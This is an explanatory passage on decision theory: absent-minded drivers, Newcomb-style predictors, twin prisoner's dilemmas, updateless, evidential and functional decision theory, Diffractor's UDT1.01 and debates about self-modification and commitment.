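The slope of this is 4 − 6c, which is zero when c is 2/3. The best policy is therefore to continue with probability 2/3, which has an expected payoff of 4/3, compared with 0 for always exiting and 1 for always continuing. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) explains that a single decision-maker can need to randomise only if it is absent-minded. Otherwise, at least one best policy is deterministic, even for a team whose members see different things.

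Now suppose that the driver has adopted this policy and reaches a junction. Will he want to stick to it? He always passes X and passes Y two thirds of the time, so if he divides his belief in proportion to how often he expects to be at each, he gives X a probability of 3/5 and Y a probability of 2/5. Suppose he asks only what his present action would cause, and expects to follow his policy at any other junction:

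| Where he is | Probability | Payoff if he continues | Payoff if he exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3/5 | 2 | 0 |
| Y | 2/5 | 1 | 4 |

The 2 is his expected payoff at Y, 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1. Continuing gains him 2 with probability 3/5 and loses him 3 with probability 2/5, so the two actions are equally good and he has no reason to depart from his policy.

If the driver's policy were to exit every time, he would know he was at X. He would then want to continue just this once, expecting to exit at Y and collect 4, but none of his policies produces that behaviour. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) makes the same observation about a similar driver, and proves that every game with imperfect recall has at least one combination of policies that no player who reasons in this causal way wants to depart from.

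A driver who treats his choice as evidence about what he does at both junctions gets a different answer. With the same beliefs about where he is, he would evaluate a policy of continuing with probability c as

3/5 · (4c − 3c²) + 2/5 · (4(1 − c) + c).

This is highest when c is 1/3, so he would abandon the best policy for one with an expected payoff of only 1. His mistake is to count his influence on Y twice. He gives Y extra weight because he may be there now, and he also credits a choice made at X with what happens at Y. *Operationalizing FDT*, a recent post on the Alignment Forum, describes this double counting as a general problem for agents that credit one decision with what several instances do. It proposes dropping the update on being there. A driver who maximises 4c − 3c² makes no such update, so he does not double count.

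### What local choices can recover

The driver who considers only his present action has no reason to depart from the best policy. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) investigate how far this extends. CDT is *causal decision theory*, which evaluates an action by what it would cause.

The argument starts with the original Newcomb's problem, in which box B is opaque. CDT ordinarily recommends taking both boxes. But suppose the predictor works by simulating the agent, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the real one or the simulation. Taking one box instead of two then gains $1,000,000 if the agent is the simulation and loses $1,000 if it is real. The average gain is $499,500, so CDT now recommends taking one box.

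Cooper and colleagues generalise this to worlds in which predictors, twins and other things act with probabilities that depend on the agent's policy in almost any way. The agent gives itself some probability of being each of these things, with more weight on those that respond more strongly to a small change in its policy. Their main theorem is that an agent with these beliefs is content to follow a policy exactly when no small shift towards any action would raise its prior expected utility. The best policy meets this condition, so an agent that considers only the effects of its present action can be content to follow it.

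Other policies can pass as well. In one of their examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting is worth 2 to Dorothea. She gets another 3 if Theodora cooperates on two separate occasions, between which Theodora loses her memory. On each occasion, Theodora in effect simulates Dorothea three times, and does what the majority of the simulations do with probability 5/6. Three of Dorothea's policies pass the test:

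| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Her expected utility |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last policy is the best and the second is the worst. The second passes because a small shift makes no difference at a minimum, just as at a maximum. Always defecting passes because Dorothea thinks she is probably one of the six simulations, and if the others all defect, she can't change the majority by cooperating and so has nothing to gain from it.

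The results apply one observation at a time if the agent holds its responses to all other observations fixed. In Dai's game, each copy can expect $5 if both toss a fair coin whatever their numbers. Changing the response to only one number makes no difference while the response to the other is a coin toss, so this policy passes the one-at-a-time test, as do the two policies worth $10. To find the best policy, the agent still has to compare whole policies.

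The theorem has two substantial conditions. First, others' behaviour must vary smoothly with the agent's policy. A predictor that responds only if the agent is completely certain to take one box violates this condition, because its response jumps at certainty. Second, each random choice must be independent of the rest, given everyone's policies.

Cooper and colleagues show that both conditions are needed. If behaviour can jump, no way of assigning these beliefs that meets three modest requirements makes the best policy acceptable in every problem. The requirements are that the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy of itself that may exist, regards its action as making that copy more likely to act the same way, and gives no probability to situations that can't arise.

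### Choosing a whole policy after conditioning

Choosing a whole policy doesn't help an agent that has already conditioned on its observation. MacDermott and colleagues calculate how much an agent loses by conditioning in transparent Newcomb, with a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time. An agent that conditions on seeing box B full takes both boxes, whether it then chooses a single action or a whole policy, and averages $11,000 over all the times it plays. An agent that had committed to leaving the $1,000 behind whenever B is full would average $990,010.

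But an agent can drop the conditioning without choosing a whole policy. MacDermott and colleagues note that functional decision theory, as Yudkowsky and Soares present it, selects only the output for the current observation. It is therefore updateless in the same way as Dai's first version of updateless decision theory.

### Conditional probabilities or counterfactuals?

Even an agent that uses its prior to compare whole policies needs to know how likely each world is under each policy. It could use the conditional probability of the world given that it follows the policy, as *evidential* versions of updateless choice do. Or it could use a counterfactual and ask what would happen if it followed the policy, as *causal* versions do. Writers disagree about which is right, and those who prefer counterfactuals disagree about what the policy can affect.

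The standard test is a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with identical programs. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. There is nothing to observe, so updating plays no role. An agent that conditions on its own choice can be sure that its twin chooses the same, so it cooperates to get 2 rather than 1. An agent that considers only physical effects holds the twin's choice fixed, and defects because this gains it 1 whatever the twin does. Functional decision theory recommends cooperating because it treats the choice as the output of the program, and a different output would change what both agents do.

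Predictors raise the same issue. According to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), causal decision theory does better than evidential decision theory in Newcomb's problem if switching between them has little enough effect on the prediction. With the usual payoffs of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the switch must change the probability that the predictor expects two boxes by less than 0.001. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that relies on the agent's genes. Someone who commits to one box after birth can't affect that prediction, even though people who make the commitment may be richer on average. A policy's score then depends on whether one counts that correlation.

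#### Objections to conditional probabilities

In Soares and Fallenstein's main case against conditional probabilities, an agent believes there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher knows whether the scandal is real and can predict the agent perfectly. The researcher sends the agent a message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The message explains all of this. An updateful evidential agent that receives the message pays, because paying then means there is no scandal and refusing means there is one.

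But this doesn't count against an evidential agent that is also updateless. An agent with a policy of paying loses $100 million in the 99.6 percent of cases without a scandal and $150 million in the rest, or $100.2 million on average. An agent with a policy of refusing loses only $0.6 million on average. The scandal is equally likely under either policy, so the updateless evidential agent refuses.

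Another of their examples does apply to policies. Suppose an agent is almost certain to take a poor action, and would take the best one only if cosmic rays had damaged it. If it takes the best action, it is probably damaged, so it would pay to have itself reset. Probabilities conditional on an unlikely policy may likewise reflect whatever strange event would lead the agent to adopt it. Yudkowsky and Soares regard treating conditional probabilities as counterfactuals as the basic error of evidential decision theory.

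#### Objections to counterfactuals

The main difficulty with counterfactuals about programs is that nobody has a satisfactory theory of them, as Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge. Levinstein and Soares (2020) note in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that a full specification of functional decision theory would need such a theory and an account of when two algorithms are similar. An agent can estimate a conditional probability by watching similar agents, but MacDermott and colleagues point out that no one can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could discover what would happen if its program gave a different output.

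They conclude that updateless evidential decision theory is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory. The two seem to give different advice only in problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion, where smoking is harmless but a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke.

*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that functional and evidential decision theory differ in more ordinary cases as well. Real agents can only approximate an ideal decision theory, and two agents will probably do so in different ways. If their programs differ, supposing that one gives a different output doesn't change the other's output, so functional decision theory recommends defecting even if the agents nearly always act alike. An evidential agent cooperates if the correlation is strong enough. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, if the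 agents make the same choice with probability q, cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth 3 − 2q, so cooperating is better when q is above 3/4.

The post considers the reply that both approximations derive from the same ideal theory, so an agent could reason as if it were choosing the ideal theory's output. It isn't clear whether this choice would really affect the other agent or whether the agent would only be pretending that it does. The post also denies that there is any neutral measure of a decision theory's success, so its argument gives a reason to prefer conditional probabilities only to someone who already thinks similar agents should cooperate.

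#### Attempts to combine the two

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues that the payoff an agent expects conditional on an action should equal the payoff it expects if it *were* to take that action. If the two differ, someone can sell the agent a set of bets that is certain to lose money. This argument doesn't depend on intuitions about cooperation. But the post also treats a problem called Troll Bridge as serious. In this problem, a troll blows up a bridge if an agent whose reasoning is inconsistent crosses it. An evidential agent can reason its way to believing that crossing would prove it inconsistent, so it never crosses, even when the bridge is safe. The post proposes computing counterfactuals separately from conditional probabilities, and requiring them to match in real situations but not in every hypothetical one.

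*Operationalizing FDT* tries to define what it means to intervene on a program's output. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver predicts whether the hitchhiker's program pays, so whether he is in the city depends on that output. To conclude that he should pay, he must forget that he has arrived when he evaluates his options. The post therefore has the agent forget any observation that depends on its choice. It leaves open whether the agent should consider what its choice is evidence for or ignore it, as a causal theory would require.

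Even under this proposal, the agent refuses to pay in a version of counterfactual mugging that uses a fact of arithmetic instead of a coin, unless it adopts a separate policy of honouring commitments it would have made before learning the fact. The agent also has to decide which facts depend on its choice, and for now the proposal leaves part of that to intuition.

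## What should an agent do when it cannot plan its response in advance?

An agent that compares policies has to calculate how well each would do, and the results affect what it does, just as the weather does. But the traveller's policy has entries for rain and sun, and none for having just calculated that carrying the umbrella is worth 0.9. In *UDT1.01*, Diffractor (2024) tries to adapt updateless decision theory to agents that learn things they have no entry for. The name places the theory between Dai's first version, often called UDT1.0, and his 2010 revision, UDT1.1.

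### Observations that a table cannot cover

Diffractor treats any data that affect the agent's actions as an observation. An observation is *plannable* if the agent could put it in a lookup table beforehand, as the traveller does with rain, and *unplanned* if the agent couldn't or didn't. For example, a government might choose its wartime policy partly by estimating how much its conduct in war affects the chance of war. A different estimate would have led to a different policy, so the estimate is an observation. It is unplanned because the policy has no entry for it.

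Adding rows for such estimates creates a need for more rows. Suppose the traveller adds a row to his table for each value he might calculate for carrying the umbrella. To fill in the row for 0.9, he has to work out how his response there would affect worlds where the calculation came out at −0.2. The enlarged table has no row for the result of this new calculation, and if he adds one, he faces the same problem again.

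The table is large. An agent that receives n yes-or-no observations can end up in any of 2ⁿ situations. Five signs of the weather therefore give the traveller 32 situations and, with two possible actions in each, about 4.3 billion policies. If he also does a calculation after each sign and rounds the result to one of eight values, he has more than a million situations, and the number of policies has over 300,000 digits.

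An agent can't avoid unplanned observations by including everything it might work out in its prior. Getting definite numbers out of a rich prior takes long calculations, and their results are also observations the agent hasn't planned for.

Deciding late helps here for the same reason that looking out of the window does, which is that the choice can depend on more information. Diffractor therefore says that an agent that can use observations it didn't plan for should do at least as well as one that commits to a plan in advance and ignores them.

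### Outside influence as a number

If the environment can react to the agent's whole policy in any way at all, describing it takes a huge amount of data. By Diffractor's formula, two actions and five yes-or-no observations require about 275 billion numbers. An assumption called *local affineness* reduces this to about 4,000. It requires that changing the response in one situation has the same effect on the next observation in another, whatever the rest of the policy is. For an agent with two actions, the probability that the next observation in some situation is "yes" is then

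P(yes) = c + Σ m(s) · x(s), summing over all situations s.

Here c is a constant and x(s) is the probability that the agent takes the first action in situation s. The number m(s) is the change in the probability of "yes" if the agent switches from the second action to the first in s. Its absolute value is the *influence measure*. An influence of 0.03 means that the switch changes the probability by three percentage points.

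A case with two branches shows how an agent can use this number. Suppose a river is about to flood one of two farms, with equal chance. If it floods the neighbour's farm, the farmer can spend two days helping. If it floods the farmer's own, the neighbour may come and save him ten days of work. The neighbour is a fairly good judge of character, so he comes with probability 0.6 if the farmer would have helped him and 0.3 if not. If the farmer would help with probability x, the neighbour comes with probability 0.3 + 0.3x. The farmer's response to a flood on the neighbour's farm therefore has an influence of 0.3 on whether the neighbour comes when the farmer's own farm floods.

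| Branch | Probability | Effect of being willing to help | Contribution to prior value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour's farm floods | 0.5 | Lose 2 days | −1 day |
| Farmer's own farm floods | 0.5 | 0.3 × 10 days saved | +1.5 days |

Under the prior, being willing to help gains the farmer half a day on average, and it would be a gain at any influence above 0.2. An updateful farmer who sees his neighbour's fields under water considers only the two days helping would take and stays at home, unless helping has some later benefit. The updateless farmer needs one more number than the updateful farmer, but he doesn't need a full account of how the neighbour would react to every policy.

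Local affineness is a strong assumption, but an agent that roughly knows its own policy can often approximate it. Near that policy, the agent can replace the true relation between responses and probabilities with its tangent, a straight line. The approximation is good for small changes from that policy, but for large ones the line may give "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

If it never does so for any policy, the agent's total influence on any one yes-or-no event is at most 1. To see why, compare the policy that raises the event's probability in every situation with the one that lowers it in every situation. The event's probabilities under these two policies differ by the total influence, and two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

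This limit bears on a common worry that updateless agents will remain bound forever by plans made when they knew almost nothing. As a rule of thumb, Diffractor suggests that if a situation is more probable than the agent's influence from it on some early event, the agent should mostly do what is best in that situation. Otherwise, it should mostly choose based on its influence on the early event. The expected number of times the agent faces situations of the second kind is the sum of their probabilities, which is smaller than the agent's total influence from those situations and so is at most 1.

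The rule doesn't account for how much is at stake in each place, and each early event has its own limit. The limit is an average over the agent's prior, so if events unfold in a way the prior made very improbable, the agent may keep deferring to its early self indefinitely. The assumption also excludes some environments that an agent might believe in. Suppose an agent suspects that a being punishes it at the outset if it will ever depart from a certain plan. Its influence on that punishment is then high in every situation, and nothing it sees later can show that the being doesn't exist.

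### Improving a response in small steps

Even when a response has a steady effect on probabilities, its effect on expected utility may vary. Diffractor illustrates this with a game in which an agent can take a safe payoff of 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is ready. The monster is ready with probability p, the same as the agent's probability of fighting. The expected payoff is

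V(p) = 0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p².

The best policy is to fight 25 percent of the time, which gives an expected payoff of 0.5625. An agent can find this policy in small steps. The slope of V is 0.5 − 2p, so the agent should fight a little more often if it currently fights 10 percent of the time, and a little less often if it fights 40 percent of the time.

UDT1.01 mostly works this way, but it calculates the slope only once. The agent estimates its current policy, finds the action that would most improve overall value if taken slightly more often, and takes that action. This rule can still produce a mixture in a game where the best policy is one. The agent fights if it expects to fight less than a quarter of the time, and takes the safe payoff if it expects to fight more often. If it predicts itself well, its expectation has to stay close to one quarter, so it fights about that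 often.

Small steps can still lead to a policy that is only locally best. In the earlier game where Omega pays $10 for saying B after both results of a coin toss and $1 for saying A after both, an agent considering its answer to heads moves towards B only if it expects to say B on tails with probability above 1/11. Diffractor hopes, based on how such methods usually perform, that agents with very many responses to adjust will rarely get stuck.

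An agent that keeps learning must also choose which self's estimates to use, because its earlier and later selves may disagree about its influence. For ordinary effects on the future, UDT1.01 uses the agent's present estimates. For effects on another branch, it uses the estimates of the last self that did not yet know which branch it was in. A later self no longer has a stake in the other branch, and a much earlier one would prefer to wait for better information. The farmer would therefore use his estimate of the neighbour's character from just before the flood.

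This does not bind the farmer to a fixed promise. If helping turned out to take 20 days instead of two, the lost time would outweigh the 1.5 days he expected to gain, and he would stay at home. A last correction covers cases where an earlier self expects the later one to make a mistake, such as overlooking the special effect of committing early.

### How far the optimality result goes

Suppose an agent's plan assigns a mixture of algorithms to each plannable observation, and the agent will run them on whatever it works out when the time comes. Diffractor reports a proof that, at any plannable observation, adding a little UDT1.01 to the mixture does at least as well as adding a little of any other algorithm. So the agent would approve of using UDT1.01 more, whatever its current plan.

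The proof covers agents with finitely many possible observations at each step and finitely many actions. At every point, the agent also has estimates of its utility, its own policy and its influence elsewhere. Diffractor calls the assumptions behind the result "concerningly strong" and postpones a full discussion of them. The sequence lists five of ten planned posts, and the algorithm was due in the eighth, so the result is difficult to check for now. The result also concerns small additions to a plan, so it doesn't establish that UDT1.01 finds the best whole policy.

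A related argument supports leaving decisions to a later self that has had more time to think. Its most doubtful assumption is that an agent expects its later self to rate any given action at least as highly as choosing that action now. This assumption fails if an opponent can see a commitment the agent makes today but is not clever enough to foresee what the agent would choose tomorrow.

Diffractor also tried to use a *logical inductor* for the agent's estimates, but could not make it work. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before it can prove or disprove them. For example, it might give a 10 percent chance that a distant digit of pi is 7, and revise this as it calculates. Demski and Pace explain in *Logical Induction* that the theory counts beliefs as good if it is computationally difficult to win bets against them. Diffractor later found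 a way to query an inductor about a vast number of possibilities on which it has no explicit beliefs, but this did not fully solve the problem.

Demski and colleagues describe two difficulties that any updateless agent built on a logical inductor would face. The first is that an inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, because it has done so little computation. An agent that acts on what it would have wanted at that stage is therefore choosing almost arbitrarily. The second is that if an observation is the agent's entire state of belief, a sentence describing it has to list every probability the inductor has assigned so far. Such a sentence is far longer than any the inductor has yet assigned a probability to. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that deals with the second problem, but it does not yet give the agent sensible beliefs about what would follow from its own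 responses.

### Binding a later self

Such a poor prior may be a reason for an agent to update on everything it learns. The main argument against doing so is that an agent that expects to update may want to prevent itself from updating. For example, before Omega tosses its coin, an updateful agent would pay up to $4,950 for a device that makes it pay Omega on heads.

Demski and colleagues study when one self of an agent *trusts* another, meaning that it would not prefer to modify the other if given the chance. They say a set of properties *tiles* if each self that has them trusts its successors to keep them.

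The first theorem of Demski and colleagues is about choosing whole policies. Suppose a robot could either rewire itself with a soldering iron or pretend to do so and then act as if it had. They assume that a policy's value depends only on outward behaviour, so the pretence is worth as much as the real change. So for every policy that involves self-modification, some policy without it is at least as good. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes all its choices at once, whereas in practice an earlier self has to trust a later one whose choices it can't yet predict.

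Demski and colleagues therefore prove a second kind of result for Dai's first version, which chooses one response at a time. The agent's earlier self knows only that its later self will use the same rule. The proof also assumes, among other things, that each self-modification changes only one response and that separately chosen responses fit together. The agent must also know how good its later choice will be without knowing what that choice is. Demski and colleagues describe their theorems as sketches and the limits on self-modification as severe.

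A commenter on Demski's *In defense of open-minded UDT* doubts that updateless agents trust their successors in general. In the commenter's example, a person deciding how to program a machine probably decides much as other people do. If the machine makes the choice itself a thousand years later, its decision will have more in common with those of other machines. The person may not want the machine to act on correlations that the person's own choice lacks. Demski replies that the example depends on how a decision comes about, which a fair problem should ignore. The commenter accepts that assuming fairness would remove the counterexample but considers that a large assumption.

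Another objection is that an updateful agent can have consistent plans. A commenter on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) cites the theory of sophisticated choice, in which an agent predicts what it will later want and plans accordingly. Such an agent never plans to pay Omega, so it never breaks a plan. Dai replies that, if it could, it would still turn itself into an agent that pays before the coin is tossed. So an agent can want to bind itself even when its plans are consistent, though doing so is only as sensible as its understanding, at that point, of what lies ahead.

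### What an updateless agent gives up

Soto's objection concerns earlier selves that understand too little. Suppose Omega replaces its coin flip with whether the trillionth digit of pi is even or odd, which the agent does not know. According to its prior, the agent does best if its response doesn't depend on the digit. But knowing the digit could be useful elsewhere, and the agent faces a similar choice about every fact it might learn. Soto concludes that agents face a trade-off between the benefits of learning and the strategic benefits of ignoring what they learn.

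The trade-off becomes dangerous when several agents try to influence one another. For example, two drivers heading towards each other must each choose whether to swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, the driver who goes straight gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both swerve, they get 0, and if neither does, they get −10. Committing to go straight is better than swerving for a driver who is more than 90 percent sure that the other will swerve. If both are 95 percent sure, each expects 0.45 from committing, so both commit and they crash. A driver who waited to see what the other did would avoid the crash, but an opponent who knew this would commit to going straight. Each driver may therefore want to commit before thinking about the other, since thinking might reveal a reason to swerve.

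An agent can be *partially updateless*, responding to some facts as an updateful agent would while keeping its earlier view of others. With three facts there are eight possible combinations, and with ten there are 1,024, counting the fully updateful and fully updateless cases. Not all of these can be ranked by how updateless they are. For example, an agent that ignores only the first fact is neither more nor less updateless than one that ignores only the second.

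Soto argues that no rule independent of the agent's beliefs can determine which facts to ignore. Soto's earlier work with Demski left this choice as a free parameter. The agent also cannot learn everything first and then decide what to use, because other agents can exploit a decision that depends on all the facts, and a decision that does not is made in ignorance. Agents with different priors may also choose different commitments and fail to coordinate.

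Soto compares agents that stake everything on their prior to gamblers who maximise expected wealth. Such gamblers tend not to last as long as more cautious ones. But an agent that always gives way to others may lose most of what it has, so the comparison does not show which kind of agent would do better over time.

### Replies to Soto

Yudkowsky replied that updateless agents have no reason to avoid information, because knowing more cannot hurt them in the way it can hurt an updateful agent. Soto accepts this but says the problem remains, because the agent must still use its prior to decide whether an action should depend on a fact, and that decision may be wrong.

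One proposal is to update on the results of calculations but not on observations of the world. The agent would then never have a reason to avoid thinking, and could still cooperate with many predictors. The commenter who proposed this accepts that the agent would lose when Omega uses a digit of pi. Soto doubts that the two kinds of information can always be separated, and worries that other agents would gain by committing before they calculate. The first problem may matter little in practice, but the second is a real drawback that the commenter has chosen to accept.

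Another reply is that an updateless agent can adopt an updateful policy wherever the prior favours one. Suppose an agent is unsure whether puppies or rainbows are valuable and gives each possibility a probability of one half. It will find out which kind of world it is in before it fills that world with one or the other. Rainbows are worth 100 in a rainbow world and puppies are worth 90 in a puppy world. In a discussion of *In defense of open-minded UDT*, a commenter uses this kind of case to show that an updateless agent can learn what to value. Demski answers with hypotheses he calls *nosy neighbours*, which also assign value to what happens in other possible worlds. If they count those worlds as much as their own, the scores change:

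| Policy | Only the agent's own world counts | Both possible worlds count |
|---|---|---|
| Make what this world values | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what the other world values | 0 | 95 |

When only its own world counts, the updateless agent does what an updateful one would. With nosy neighbours, it makes rainbows even after learning that it is in a puppy world. Its response there has outside influence, since rainbows in the puppy world also count under the hypothesis that rainbows are valuable. Soto's more general point about this reply is that an updateless agent can choose an updateful strategy from its prior, but can't later change its mind about which updateful strategy was best.

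The commenter asks whether nosy hypotheses make sense. Demski thinks some do, but his argument does not depend on this, because a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense that he thinks is hard to rule out without learning. Another commenter suggests that strange hypotheses will cancel out, as No-mega and its opposite might. Demski concedes that he overstated how certain such hypotheses were to prevent learning, but he does not expect them to cancel completely.

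*Open-minded* updatelessness would let the agent revise its prior when it becomes aware of a new possibility or finds a better principle for choosing priors. Soto sees this as a way to find safer partial commitments, though it does not remove the trade-off. Demski also considers a stricter condition on learning. For each prior the agent comes to hold, all its decisions after some point must agree with that prior's updateless advice. The original prior must also eventually agree with that advice, so the condition excludes any starting prior in which nosy neighbours permanently outweigh the evidence.
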